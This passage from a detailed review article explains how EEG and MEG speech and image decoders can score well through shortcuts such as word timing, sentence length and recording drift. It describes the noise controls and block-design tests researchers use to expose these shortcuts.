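The decoder also scored above chance, at 5.8%, on synthetic signals without overlap, probably because each sentence still came with one window per word, which let the decoder count the words.

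Jayalath and Parker Jones also took the decoders they had trained on the first person's data and tested them on recordings from 32 other people. The synthetic version again did about as well as the MEG version. They then repeated the experiment with two other datasets, one of people listening to Sherlock Holmes stories and the other to *The Little Prince*. Synthetic signals matched MEG in both.

Two of the original nine datasets provide a natural experiment because they gave every word the same amount of time, whatever its length. In one, people read *The Little Prince* on a screen that showed each word for 250 milliseconds and then went blank for 50, so a new word appeared every 300 milliseconds within a sentence. In the other, 295 people read English sentences. With constant timing, the windows overlap just as much, but the overlap contains no information about the word. Jayalath and Parker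 Jones point out that these are the only two datasets in which d'Ascoli and colleagues had found no benefit from encoding the windows together. If the transformer's advantage came from context in the brain's responses, it should have appeared in the reading datasets too.

The *Little Prince* data also hint that the decoder used word timing. With a list of 250 words, d'Ascoli and colleagues report top-10 accuracies between 26% and 33% for individual listeners and between 19% and 38% for individual readers. All the listeners heard the same audio and so had the same timing cue, which means a decoder that relied on it would give them similar scores however much their brain responses differed. Readers might also vary more for other reasons, such as differences in attention, so this evidence is weaker than the finding that the transformer didn't help.

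Synthetic signals don't always score as well as brain recordings. Jayalath and Parker Jones ran the same control on the first version of Meta's Brain2Qwerty, which decodes typing from windows aligned to keystrokes. The decoder identified 34.9% of characters from MEG and 6.8% from synthetic signals, where chance is 3.45%. The windows may contain some information about typing rhythm, but that information accounts for little of the decoder's score.

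### Whether the trained decoder uses the timing

The equal scores prove that timing is enough to produce the result, but not that the decoder trained on real MEG relies on timing. That decoder could in principle have learned to read words from the brain and reached 22.3% by coincidence. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about the MEG decoder's own predictions.

An obvious test would be to check whether it picks short words when the true word is short. But a decoder that recognized "the" from brain activity would pass this test too, since "the" and the words it might confuse with it are mostly short. Jayalath and Parker Jones therefore compared different occurrences of the same word. The steps were:

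1. Take one occurrence of a word and list the decoder's ten best candidates.
2. Measure how far the typical durations of those candidates are from the actual duration of this occurrence.
3. Replace that duration with the duration of another occurrence of the same word, and measure again.

If someone in the audiobook says "the" unusually slowly, a decoder that relies on timing will shift towards longer candidates for that occurrence. These candidates will fit the slow "the" better than they fit a randomly chosen "the", so the mismatch will grow in step 3. A decoder that recognizes the word whatever its duration should show little or no increase. The mismatch grew much more for the decoder that encodes windows together than for the one that encodes them separately.

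They also built a predictor that used only durations and word frequencies, and compared its probabilities with those of each decoder. For test occurrence $i$, let $p_i$ be the decoder's probabilities over the 50 words and $q_i$ the probabilities from duration. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The researchers calculated how much it rose when they paired each $p_i$ with the duration of a randomly chosen occurrence $\pi(i)$:

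$$\Delta_{\text{JS}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left[ \text{JS}(p_i, q_{\pi(i)}) - \text{JS}(p_i, q_i) \right]$$

A large value means that the decoder's predictions follow the duration of each occurrence of a word. The value was much larger for the decoders that encode windows together, on both MEG and synthetic signals, than for the one that encodes them separately. The MEG decoder was also considerably more accurate on words whose durations vary little, as one would expect if it identified words by their duration.

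They then removed the overlap by rebuilding natural sentences. They kept the word order but took each word's window from a different place in the recordings, so that no two windows in a sentence shared any samples. The original MEG decoder's accuracy fell sharply. Some of the drop could be due to unfamiliar input, so they retrained the decoder on rebuilt sentences. Its accuracy partly recovered, but it still did no better than a decoder that encodes each word separately.

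Together these results make it very likely that the MEG decoder relies heavily on timing, but they don't show whether a transformer could gain anything from real context. Rebuilding a sentence from separate recordings also removes any brain activity that carries over from one word to the next. Jayalath and Parker Jones acknowledge that encoding words together might help if the words were far enough apart not to overlap.

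### Noise, durations and jitter

Two months later, Zhang and colleagues reported the same problem after testing MEG-XL and the decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues. Top-10 accuracy was 63.7% on brain recordings and 63.2% on noise, with chance at 20%. Their noise was simpler than the pulses of Jayalath and Parker Jones. They made it by passing independent random numbers through the same frequency filter as the recordings. The decoder can therefore find the overlap without conspicuous features in the signal.

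They also replaced every value in each window with the word's duration, leaving no brain activity or overlap to exploit. The two decoders averaged 60.9% with 50 candidate words and 29.8% with 250. When every window held the same constant, as described earlier, both averages were close to chance, so the difference comes from word duration alone.

Their remaining test of the word-duration cue added jitter. They shifted each window by its own random amount $\varepsilon_i$, drawn evenly from $-j$ to $j$, and raised $j$ in steps from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 2 seconds. The shift that best aligns two neighbouring windows then changes from $d$ to

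$$d + \varepsilon_{i+1} - \varepsilon_i$$

With $j$ at 0.2 seconds, the typical error in the interval is already about 0.16 seconds, more than half the average interval in the audiobook recordings. Accuracy fell markedly as the jitter increased, for both noise and brain recordings. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current decoders can't identify words reliably once the timing information is badly degraded.

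Noise contains no information except timing, so the fall can only come from losing it. In brain recordings, jitter also damages information that a decoder needs to identify words from brain activity. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that simple linear decoders extract most information from the first half-second after a word begins. The windows of Zhang and colleagues ran from 0.5 seconds before the word to 2.5 seconds after it. With jitter of up to 2 seconds, a quarter of the windows miss that first half-second entirely. In most of the others, the response is at an unknown position among the responses to about ten other words, and nothing marks which word the decoder should name. Even a very good decoder of brain activity would therefore do badly.

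Jitter therefore confirms where the noise score comes from, but the drop on brain recordings doesn't show how much of the accuracy on those recordings came from timing. A more informative test would shift all the windows of a sentence by the same random amount, which would preserve the intervals between them and disrupt only their alignment with the brain's response. If accuracy stayed high, the decoder must be relying on the intervals. Encoding each word separately does the opposite, removing the intervals while keeping the alignment.

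### Decoding each word on its own

Jayalath and Parker Jones turned that manipulation into a decoder, SimpleB2T. Ending each window where its word ends would not fix the problem, because the window's length would reveal the word's duration. Blanking out the rest of the window would reveal it too. SimpleB2T therefore keeps the three-second windows and leaves out the transformer. A convolutional network and a few more layers turn each window into a word vector. The network has about 20 million adjustable parameters, a tenth as many as the original.

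A single MEG response is very noisy, so SimpleB2T can combine several responses to the same word. The network produces a vector of length 1 for each of $k$ responses, and the decoder averages them:

$$m = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat{z}_j, \qquad r = \lVert m \rVert, \qquad u = \frac{m}{r}$$

If the vectors all point the same way, $r$ is close to 1, and if they disagree, they partly cancel and $r$ is smaller. The score for word $w$ depends on both the average direction $u$ and the agreement $r$:

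$$A(w) = \frac{1 + \alpha r}{T}\; u \cdot e_w$$

Here $e_w$ is the word's embedding, $T$ is a constant that the researchers set on separate data, and $\alpha$ controls how much agreement counts. This is the brain's part of the two-part sentence score described earlier, so when the responses agree, they count for more against the language model. With five responses per word, raising $\alpha$ from zero to 2 lowered the WER from 49.3% to 36.6%.

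The test used the 100 short patient requests described earlier, which nobody in the MEG machine had heard. The researchers assembled each request from MEG responses to the same words in audiobooks and other material, so neighbouring windows didn't overlap. With the language model, SimpleB2T had a WER of 65.6% using one response per word and 36.6% using five. The share of sentences with every word correct rose from 6.4% with one response to 26.0% with five. On a more varied set of 100 sentences, the WER fell from 76.3% to 44.8%.

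The original decoder did not benefit from repetition. With the same language model, its WER was 77.3% from one response and 79.4% from five, both worse than the 73.8% that the language model reached with no brain input. The comparison somewhat favours SimpleB2T, because the original decoder was trained on overlapping windows but tested on windows without overlap. Retraining it without overlap only reduced its WER with five responses to 79.2%.

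SimpleB2T could have had its own shortcut, because a three-second window also contains the brain's response to later words, which may make the target easy to guess. Jayalath and Parker Jones used a language model to estimate how predictable each target was from the words after it, then compared occurrences of the same word. Later words seem to contribute little to accuracy. Without a language model in the decoder, accuracy was 24.0% for targets that were hard to predict and 27.1% for easier ones. With a language model, the figures were 65.3% and 64.9%.

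The 36.6% is encouraging, but it isn't close to a working device. Jayalath and Parker Jones compare it with the 25.6% that Moses and colleagues reached with an implant. The participant in that study could not speak and attempted each word in a sentence once. SimpleB2T decodes what a healthy person heard, and it needs five responses per word to come near 25.6%. It also receives the number of words in the sentence and each word's start time.

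Some newer decoders still encode overlapping windows together. Yang and Duan (2026), in *Technical Report on RUNE*, process up to 50 consecutive windows at a time and report a top-10 accuracy of 64.12% with 50 words, 16.92 points above the published MEG-XL results. They fixed two faults in the MEG-XL software, which added 7.17 points, and trained a better rule for choosing a word from the network's output, which added another 3.77. Both improvements could help a decoder make better use of brain activity, of timing, or of both. They list timing cues among the limitations but don't measure how much of the score depends on them. Zhang and colleagues got 63.2% from noise, and although their test data differ, the RUNE result can't be interpreted without a noise control.

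### Whether word onsets are a fair input

SimpleB2T removes the comparison between windows but still needs someone to mark where each word starts. D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledged that their method requires this, and suggested that training methods from speech recognition might avoid it because they don't need the timing of each word. Jayalath and Parker Jones are willing to supply the start times, but Zhang and colleagues leave them out of the evaluation they propose.

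The disagreement is partly about how well a program can find word onsets in brain recordings. Zhang and colleagues trained two standard networks to find them in two datasets, counting a detection as correct if it fell within 50 milliseconds of a true onset. On average, the networks found 60.9% of the onsets. Their specificity, which measures how well they avoided marking onsets where there were none, was only 42.9%. If detections were independent, the chance of finding all six onsets in a six-word sentence would be $0.609^6$, or about 5%, without accounting for false detections. When the researchers simulated such errors, the word error rate of the decoded sentences rose, although it was already high with the true onsets.

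Other detectors may well outperform these two networks. Mantegna and colleagues report that the winning entry in an earlier round of their competition distinguished speech from silence in MEG with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed and false detections) of 95.6%. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, success at that task doesn't show that a program can locate individual words. In fluent speech one word usually runs straight into the next, so there is often no silence between them to detect.

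Jayalath and Parker Jones have in mind a device whose user attempts one word at a time, which would make word onsets easier to find. If the user pauses after each attempt, distinguishing speech from silence might be enough to find them. The user could also repeat a word to supply the several responses that SimpleB2T needs.

This is a good defence of SimpleB2T, but it doesn't justify the 22.3%. If a user pauses between words, the interval from one onset to the next depends mainly on the length of the pause, so a decoder that had learned from audiobooks that short intervals mean "the" would be misled. In fluent speech, the intervals do depend on the words, but current programs can't find the onsets accurately enough to measure those intervals.

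A device could still use duration legitimately if a detector found both the start and the end of an attempted word in the brain signal, because the duration would then be information from the brain. In the experiments on overlapping windows, the duration came instead from a transcript that a patient's device wouldn't have.

For that reason it makes sense to treat the two uses of onsets separately. Researchers can state that they assume known onsets when cutting windows, and the result then applies to devices that can find the onsets. Letting a network compare the onsets of neighbouring words gives it a second source of information about the answer. Such a decoder needs to beat the 22.9% that intervals alone can achieve, rather than the 2% chance level.

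## Sentence length as a key to a memorized sentence

Word timing helps a decoder even with new sentences, because a word like "the" is usually short wherever it occurs. The duration of a whole sentence helps mainly when the decoder has memorized that sentence. If only one memorized sentence lasts 2.37 seconds, the decoder can use that duration to output the sentence in full, but the same duration provides almost no information about the words in a new sentence.

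This shortcut combines the two previous ones: a timing cue picks the sentence, and output retrieval supplies the words. If $T(x)$ is the length of the recording, the decoder computes

$$f(x) = s_{k(T(x))}$$

Makin's decoder seems to have used brain activity to find the sentence's position $k$ on the list. Here, the sentence's length is enough to find $k$, whatever the recording contains.

### Fifty sentences and a stopwatch

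Suppose that a training set has 50 sentences, with durations spread evenly and at random over a range of five seconds, and that the decoder receives each duration in steps of 10 milliseconds. That makes 500 steps. Each of the other 49 sentences has a 499 in 500 chance of missing a given sentence's step, so the probability that the sentence has its step to itself is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{49} \approx 0.91$$

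Duration alone therefore identifies about 45 of the 50 sentences. A lookup table that also guesses among sentences that share a step would do slightly better. On average it gets one sentence right per occupied step, and the 50 sentences occupy about 47.6 steps, so it is right 95% of the time. Using no brain activity, it would have a word error rate of around 5%.

Length identifies a sentence less reliably as the list grows. With 661 sentences, the number in the English dataset that NeuSpeech used, only 27% would fall on a step that no other sentence shares over the same five seconds, though the lookup table would still be right about 55% of the time. Real durations cluster, which lowers both figures.

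The example assumes that a sentence lasts the same time whenever it is heard, which is true when people listen to recordings. *BrainECHO* (2024) reports that the 27 people in that English dataset heard the same four stories, read by text-to-speech voices, in two identical sessions. A sentence can therefore occur in more than 50 brain recordings, with the same duration in each.

People who speak at their own pace never repeat a sentence with exactly the same timing. Suppose the duration varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds, which is 5% of a three-second sentence. The usual durations of the 50 sentences are only 0.1 seconds apart on average, so a repeat will often be closer to another sentence's usual duration. A decoder that picks the sentence with the nearest usual duration would be right about a quarter of the time, compared with 95% before and 2% for guessing.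 Makin's participants read aloud, which may help explain why noise with the original lengths produced a WER of about 100%.

### How length reaches the decoder

Padding is one way a decoder can receive a sentence's duration unintentionally. Networks process recordings in batches, and all recordings in a batch must have the same length, so the software fills up the shorter ones with zeros. A two-second sentence in a batch whose longest sentence lasts five seconds ends in three seconds of zeros. If the network averages over all five seconds, the result is only 40% as large as it would be without the zeros, and its size reveals the duration.

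To keep the zeros out of the calculation, programmers add an attention mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which time points are real. But the number of ones is itself the duration. Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *The Semantic Bottleneck*, use the mask $m_t$ to average the network's internal values $H_t$ over real time points only:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_t m_t H_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

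Dividing by the number of real time points removes the dilution, but some trace of length may remain because an average over more time points is less noisy.

Absolute position codes are a second way for sentence length to reach the network. A transformer does not track order by default, so its designers add to each time point a vector that depends on its position. With absolute codes, position 237 has its own vector. At 100 measurements a second, a sentence of 2.37 seconds ends with that vector, and a shorter sentence never contains it. The network can therefore infer the duration from the last real time point, even if the mask hides all the padding. Relative codes depend only on how far apart two time points are. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that treats all distances beyond 50 time points alike, which makes the total length much harder to recover.

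The third route is the number of word vectors. The decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues passes one vector per word to its transformer, so the number of vectors equals the number of words. This cue is coarser than duration. If the 50 sentences had between 1 and 20 words, a lookup table based on word count could get at most 20 of them right. But word count also helps with new sentences, because a one-word sentence is often "yes" or "okay".

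Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022) found in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks* that transformers very easily learn to classify text by its length. They removed reviews so that every negative one was longer than every positive one, then trained a language model to tell the two apart. The model classified 100% of test reviews correctly when they followed the same pattern and 0% when the positive reviews were long and the negative ones short, so it was ignoring the words. Training only the embeddings, which include the position codes, didn't produce this shortcut, but training only the transformer layers did. Those layers presumably needed only the existing position codes, so leaving position codes untrained doesn't prevent a model from learning the shortcut.

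### Noise with a lower error rate than brain recordings

Zhang and colleagues tested this shortcut with two decoders that turn MEG recordings of whole sentences into phonemes. One data split tested the decoders on new sentences. The other tested them on new participants who had heard the same material as the training participants, so the test text also appeared in training. They ran both splits with brain recordings and with noise, and with absolute, relative or no position codes.

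With absolute codes and familiar sentences, the larger decoder had a phoneme error rate of 0.362 on brain recordings and 0.244 on noise. The simpler decoder showed the same pattern. Both decoders did poorly on new sentences with either input.

Retrieval predicts good results on familiar sentences and poor results on new ones. A decoder can learn that a length of 2.37 seconds goes with a particular text, but for a new sentence of 2.31 seconds it can only output a memorized text, which will be wrong. A decoder that recognized phonemes from brain activity should have decoded at least some of the new sentences and failed on noise. The timing of individual words wouldn't produce this pattern either, because that cue also works on new sentences, where a decoder given noise reached 63.2% top-10 accuracy.

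A PER of 0.244 is probably an average of sentences that are entirely right and sentences that are mostly wrong, like the 3% WER of the hypothetical sentence classifier earlier. For example, if a wrongly chosen sentence has a PER of about 0.8, a decoder that chooses the right sentence 70% of the time and makes no other errors would score 0.24.

It is odd that noise did better than real recordings. The noise contains no information about the sentence, and both versions received the same lengths, so the network must have learned to use length better when it trained on noise. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why, but there are at least three possibilities:

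- Brain recordings differ from person to person, and noise doesn't. A network that learned to read length from the recordings of 18 or 20 people may misread it in someone new, and everyone in this test was new.
- Brain recordings give the network other things to learn, including peculiarities of single recordings that help it fit the training data and are useless afterwards. With noise, length is the only thing that all recordings of a sentence have in common.
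- The test groups were small, with two people in one dataset and eight in the other, so an unusual participant could have raised the error rate for brain recordings.

Differences between people seem the most likely cause, and this would be easy to check by testing on new recordings of the same people. If the brain recordings then did as well as noise, that would confirm it.

Whatever the cause, subtracting the noise score from the brain score only compares how well two separately trained networks performed. It doesn't measure how much the brain activity contributed, because here that contribution would be negative, and recordings can't contain less than zero information.

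The result also changes how to interpret the noise test of NeuSpeech, in which Yang and colleagues trained the decoder on MEG and then fed it noise. A decoder that relies on length could also score zero on that test, because noise looks nothing like its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a second decoder on noise from the start, which gives it a fair chance to learn to use length.

Sentence duration might be a fair input if a device could measure it from brain activity. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks to find where sentences begin, and the networks found 51.2% of the onsets on average, with a specificity of 82.8%. When the team simulated much better detectors, with recall and specificity of 90%, the phoneme error rate was still above 0.8. The boundaries these simulated detectors found could be off by up to 150 milliseconds, or fifteen of the steps in the example above,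 which is too much for a decoder that depends on exact length.

### Counting the words

Zhang and colleagues tested the word-count cue in a decoder that picks words from a list. They first shifted each word's window by up to two seconds to weaken the information about single word durations. When the decoder received all the words of a sentence together, it did about as well with noise as with brain recordings. They then regrouped the same brain recordings into sequences of 50 consecutive words, ignoring sentence boundaries, so that every sequence had the same number of vectors. Top-10 accuracy fell from 28.2% to 15.2%. Both figures are probably for the 250-word list, where chance is 4%, since 15.2% would be below the 20% chance level for a 50-word list.

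Losing the word count probably explains only part of the 13-point drop. A decoder that receives one sentence at a time also has access to each word's position in the sentence, and the words likely to come first differ from those likely to come last. Sequences of 50 words remove that information too. Both cues come from sentence boundaries in the transcript, so the distinction hardly matters for the argument about shortcuts.

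The source of the remaining 15.2% is less clear. It could come from brain activity or from timing information that remains after the shifts. A noise condition with 50-word sequences would help separate the two, but the comparison includes fixed-length sequences only for brain recordings.

The word count can also reach the decoder after the network has run. SimpleB2T encodes each word separately, so its network can't count them. But as Jayalath and Parker Jones explain, the search that builds the sentence stops after the correct number of words. The decoder therefore never has to detect the end of a sentence, which a real device would have to do.

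### What is left when the length is fixed

A few months earlier, a different team had measured the effect of length in *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They converted the English story recordings described above into a form that the speech recognition model Whisper can process. The model then ranked candidates for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The input was either a whole sentence, with padding and a mask, or a three-second window cut from a sentence. The table shows how often the correct token ranked first.

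| Input | Whole sentences | Three-second windows |
|---|---|---|
| MEG | 90.6% | 5.10% |
| Noise | 66.3% | 1.53% |
| Random choice | 0.8% | 0.05% |

Without any brain activity, the model got two out of three tokens right when it had the length of the sentence. With fixed windows, its score on noise almost disappeared. Xinyu Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed windows together with a split that keeps all recordings of the same speech on one side. Fixed windows remove the length cue, and the split keeps memorized text out of the test set. Either change should be enough to stop retrieval by length, so the drop doesn't separate their effects.

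In the whole-sentence version, MEG still beat noise by 24.3 points. This suggests that the model used something in the recordings besides their length, but it could be very little. If two memorized sentences last equally long and only one starts with a pause, a single yes-or-no signal from the recording would be enough to choose between them and get every token right. That signal could also come from a faint copy of the sound in the recording equipment rather than from the brain.

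The 3.6-point gap with three-second windows isn't strong evidence either. As in NeuSpeech's test on single words, a model that always answered "the" could score close to 5.10%. The model trained on MEG may have beaten the noise baseline only because it gave common answers more often.

A separate experiment by Xinyu Zhang and colleagues is much better evidence that MEG contains usable information. They trained a network to match three-second windows of MEG with the audio the person was hearing. On speech that was not in the training data, the network picked the right audio out of 1,464 candidates 44.4% of the time. Given noise, it was right 0.079% of the time, close to the chance level of 0.068%. All windows were equally long and all candidates were different, so the network could not find the right audio from its length or by guessing common answers. The recordings therefore reflect what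 the person heard, though the network may be matching features of the sound and not words.

Sentence length affected the results again when the researchers tried to improve this score. They combined the evidence from all windows of the same sentence and gave extra weight to audio from the sentences that this evidence favoured. Long sentences have more candidates, so they collect more support by default. When the researchers corrected for this, accuracy rose to 52.1%. Without the correction it was 71.2%, because long sentences also supply most of the test windows and a bias towards them is often right. Anyone who had left out the correction would have seen only the higher score, with no sign of a problem.

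The next-token experiment had partly followed the design of the BrainECHO decoder. Landau and colleagues tested BrainECHO on recording sessions they had kept out of training, and its BLEU-1 was 6.1, compared with 5.6 for its noise control.

### Targets that change with length or position

Sentence length can also raise a score without any memorized text if the target depends on length. Landau and colleagues train a network to turn the MEG recording of a sentence into an embedding of its meaning, which another program turns back into text. Some embeddings also encode the sentence's length, so a network that has only the length can move its output closer to the right embedding, even for a new sentence. They compared three kinds of embedding by measuring how strongly sentence length correlates with the main directions in which the embeddings vary. The correlation was 0.82 for the worst and 0.43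 for the one they chose, so their choice reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

In the silent-reading experiment described earlier, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain found a similar effect with a word's position in the text instead of sentence length. The participant read about 600 words per recording run, one at a time, and the decoder had to match each word's EEG with an internal state of a language model. That state depends on all the preceding text and drifts as the story goes on, so a word's position roughly predicts its target. With EEG, the decoder's top-10 accuracy was 7.8 points above that of a shuffled control. When the researchers replaced every word's EEG with the same placeholder, the trained decoder had only position codes to use, but it still scored 2.7 points above the control. The EEG of the current word added 3.1 points and that of earlier words 1.9.

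The test text was new, so the decoder wasn't recalling sentences. With targets that depend only on the word itself, the gain from position fell to zero, and a decoder with no transformer, and therefore no position codes, gained 7.5 points from the EEG alone.

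## Recording order that gives away the label

Word onsets and sentence lengths reach a decoder through how researchers cut up the recording. The time of a trial can reach it through the signal itself, because brain recordings drift, changing slowly over minutes even when the person keeps doing the same task. For example, the gel under an EEG electrode dries, or the participant gets tired and slumps. So two recordings made ten seconds apart tend to be more alike than two made ten minutes apart.

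In a block design, the participant does all the trials of one word in a row, then all the trials of the next. A classifier can then use drift to tell when a trial took place, and infer the word from the time. Drift does little harm if the words come in random order.

### Five words in five blocks

Suppose someone imagines saying five words, 20 times each, in one block per word. The baseline of one electrode rises by one unit per trial, with random variation that has a standard deviation of three units. The signal doesn't depend on which word is imagined, but trials of the first word have baselines of roughly 1 to 20, trials of the second roughly 21 to 40, and so on. A classifier that draws its dividing lines at 20.5, 40.5, 60.5 and 80.5 makes errors only near those lines, so its accuracy is about 90%, compared with 20% by chance.

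Random cross-validation hides the fault. Researchers assign trials to parts at random, then test on each part in turn after training on the others. If trial 47 is in the test part, trials 46 and 48 are probably in the training data, with almost the same baseline and the same label. The split looks clean because no trial is in both sets. Holding out a whole block isn't possible here because it would remove one of the words from training.

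Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, express the shortcut as a formula. If $x$ is a recording that contains nothing about the word $y$ except through its block $z$, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

Drift lets a decoder estimate $P(z \mid x)$, the probability that recording $x$ comes from block $z$. In a block design, $P(y \mid z)$ is 1 for one word $y$ and 0 for the rest, so identifying the block identifies the word. If the words are recorded in random order, $P(y \mid z)$ is about one in five for every word, so knowing the block is nearly useless.

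### Imagined words in different orders

Porbadnigk, Wester and colleagues (2009), in *EEG-Based Speech Recognition*, tested this on imagined speech, which an earlier system of Wester's had seemed to recognize. In each session, one of 21 volunteers imagined saying "alpha", "bravo", "charlie", "delta" and "echo" 20 times each, blinking before and after every word to mark its start and end. Volunteers kept the EEG cap on between sessions while the researchers changed the order of the words. The classifier trained on 19 repeats of each word and was tested on the remaining one, and this was done again until every repeat had been tested.

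| Order of the words | Accuracy (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|
| Blocks of 20, alphabetical | 45.95% |
| Blocks of 20, in another order | 45.05% |
| Blocks of five, with the whole series repeated four times | 22.10% |
| Random | 19.48% |
| The five words in turn | 18.09% |

The volunteers said they could concentrate better when the same word came up repeatedly. This might have made their brain activity more consistent, which would be an innocent explanation for the higher accuracy. The short blocks should have kept some of that benefit, but accuracy was close to chance. Five repeats may be too few for concentration to improve, so the explanation is still possible.

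The classifier's errors are better evidence. It confused words from neighbouring blocks more often than words from distant ones, even when the blocks were not in alphabetical order. The errors therefore depended on when the words were recorded, not on how they sounded.

Porbadnigk and colleagues also recorded two volunteers in several block sessions. When they trained the classifier on one session and tested it on another, accuracy fell to chance. A classifier that relied on drift would fail this way, but so might one that had learned something real about the words from 20 examples of each, if the signals vary enough between sessions. Porbadnigk and colleagues concluded that the block results were probably due to drift and left open whether EEG can reveal imagined words.

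### The dispute over forty kinds of picture

A block design later produced a much more influential result. In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, Spampinato and colleagues (2017) showed six people 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes of object. All 50 photographs of a class appeared in one 25-second block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. A network given half a second of EEG identified the class 82.9% of the time, where chance is 2.5%. The network trained on 80% of the photographs, so each test photograph came from the same block as about 40 training photographs.

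Li, Johansen and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, reanalysed the data and made new recordings. An earlier version of their paper, *Training on the test set?* (2018), gives many of the figures. The published software scored 93.7% on the published data, and it still scored 92.9% when they gave it a single millisecond of EEG from a random moment while the photograph was on screen. The brain's response to a photograph develops over hundreds of milliseconds, so a classifier that relied on it should do much worse with one millisecond from an unspecified point in that response. A signal that stays nearly constant throughout a block would let a classifier identify the label from any moment.

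When Li and colleagues trained on five people and tested on the sixth, accuracy was 2.7%. They then showed the same photographs to six new people, both in blocks and in random order. Without a filter to remove slow changes, some classifiers reached 100% on the blocks, but accuracy on the random order was at chance.

In their most telling experiment, they took the recordings with random order, which still came in 40 groups of 50 photographs, and gave all the photographs in a group the same made-up label. The photographs in a group had nothing in common except when the person saw them. Accuracy again reached 100% on unfiltered data. With filtering, their best classifier averaged 53.3% on the false labels and 53.4% on the genuine block design, so having photographs of the same class in a block made almost no difference to the score.

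In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) conceded that the original analysis had used unfiltered data by mistake and that drift had inflated its result. But they reported that a newer network reached 48.8% on the same recordings after they were filtered to keep only frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz. They also argued that Li's recordings contained far more drift than theirs, because Li's participants watched for over 23 minutes with no reported break, while their own had four sessions of about four minutes each. Bored participants stop attending to the photographs, which would leave little in the signal besides drift.

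They supported this with two experiments. If drift identifies a block, a network should assign the blank screen between two blocks to one of the neighbouring classes. Their networks did so 3.8% to 9.1% of the time, where chance is 5%. For the second experiment, they made recordings with random order in sessions of about 11.5 minutes. With false block labels, accuracy was 5.1% to 11.4%, much lower than Li's 53.3%. With the true labels, it was 2.1% to 3.0%, about chance.

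### What the reply answered

The reply does show that the amount of drift varies between experiments, so Li's 53.3% can't be used to estimate how much drift contributed to the original result. When Palazzo and colleagues ran their own version of Li's best classifier on each person separately, it scored 33.5% on the block design and 19.6% on false labels. Li had found no such gap. Still, the classifier's margin above chance on false labels was more than half its margin on the block design.

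The reply doesn't fix the test, because every test photograph behind the 48.8% still shares a block with training photographs. Palazzo and colleagues recommend pooling the data of all six people, arguing that each person's drift is different, so a network would have to learn something more general. But in one of their own experiments, pooling didn't protect the newer network. When they added an artificial drift to the recordings, that network scored 80.3% on single people and 91.6% on pooled data. Pooling did protect some of the other networks.

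The blank-screen test is also weaker than it looks, because a person looking at a blank screen is in a different state from one watching a stream of photographs. A network trained only on photographs might misclassify the blanks even if it relies on drift within the blocks.

Palazzo and colleagues also consider drift unlikely at 55 to 95 Hz because activity at those frequencies changes quickly. A 70 Hz wave repeats every 14 milliseconds, but its strength can rise and fall over minutes. Muscle tension is one possible cause. *How large an effect would we have seen?* (Adeika and Osuagwu, 2026) cites recordings from people given muscle-paralysing drugs, which indicate that most scalp activity above 20 Hz normally comes from muscles. A slowly tightening jaw could therefore reveal when a signal was recorded in the band where the newer network did best.

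Palazzo and colleagues attribute the chance-level result on the random-order recordings to the experimental design. When unrelated photographs follow each other every half second, the response to one is still going on when the next appears, and people may process categories differently when they are mixed. The objection is reasonable, and longer gaps between photographs would test it. Until someone runs that test, their method has no above-chance result without blocks.

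More data alone helps very little. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020), in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, recorded one person's responses to 1,000 presentations of each of the 40 classes in random order. Accuracy was above chance by a small but statistically significant margin. The signal seems to contain some information about the class, but far less than accuracies of 82.9% or 48.8% would suggest.

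The same laboratory then tested the newer network directly. In *Confounds in the Data* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2022), the network scored 65.0% on the original split, 2.6% on people it had not trained on, and about chance on trials in random order. Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues continued the argument in *Rebuttal to 'Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning''* (2024), objecting to another test that their method had failed. That test used EEG averaged over several trials of the same class, and some rival methods had beaten chance on it.

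The original recordings can't resolve the dispute, because each person saw each class in only one block. A new experiment could meet both sides' objections by using short sessions with breaks and showing each class in several blocks, in a different order each time.

### EEG from watermelons

Xu and colleagues recorded drift without brain activity by putting EEG caps on ten watermelons for more than an hour each. They labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had watched Spampinato's photographs, and a simple network identified the assigned class 88.8% of the time. When they labelled EEG from people listening to speech in the same way, the network scored 69.8%, although the listeners had not seen the photographs.

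They also copied the design of an emotion experiment in which several blocks share each label, so they could hold out whole blocks. Accuracy on the watermelon data was 88.7% with a random split and 24.7% with whole blocks held out, close to the 25% expected by chance.

The watermelon recordings show that drift is enough to produce a score like Spampinato's, but they don't show that his network used drift. They also ran for over an hour without a break, so Palazzo's objection to long sessions applies to them too. Xu and colleagues disagree with Palazzo's group about filtering and report high accuracy in every frequency band. In people, part of the drift comes from brain rhythms whose strength stays correlated for hundreds of seconds. Those rhythms have the same frequencies as the brain's responses to pictures or words, so no filter can remove the rhythms and keep the responses.

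### Tests that reveal drift

The noise control that exposed word timing would miss this shortcut. Freshly generated noise has no drift, so a classifier trained on it would score at chance, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the original score came from brain activity. Shuffling labels trial by trial fails in the same way, because it breaks the link between label and time as well as the link between label and brain activity.

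False labels assigned by block stay correlated with time. When the recordings were made in random order, a classifier's accuracy on these labels measures how well it can exploit drift. Random order is also the best prevention, because the time of a trial then gives no information about its true label.

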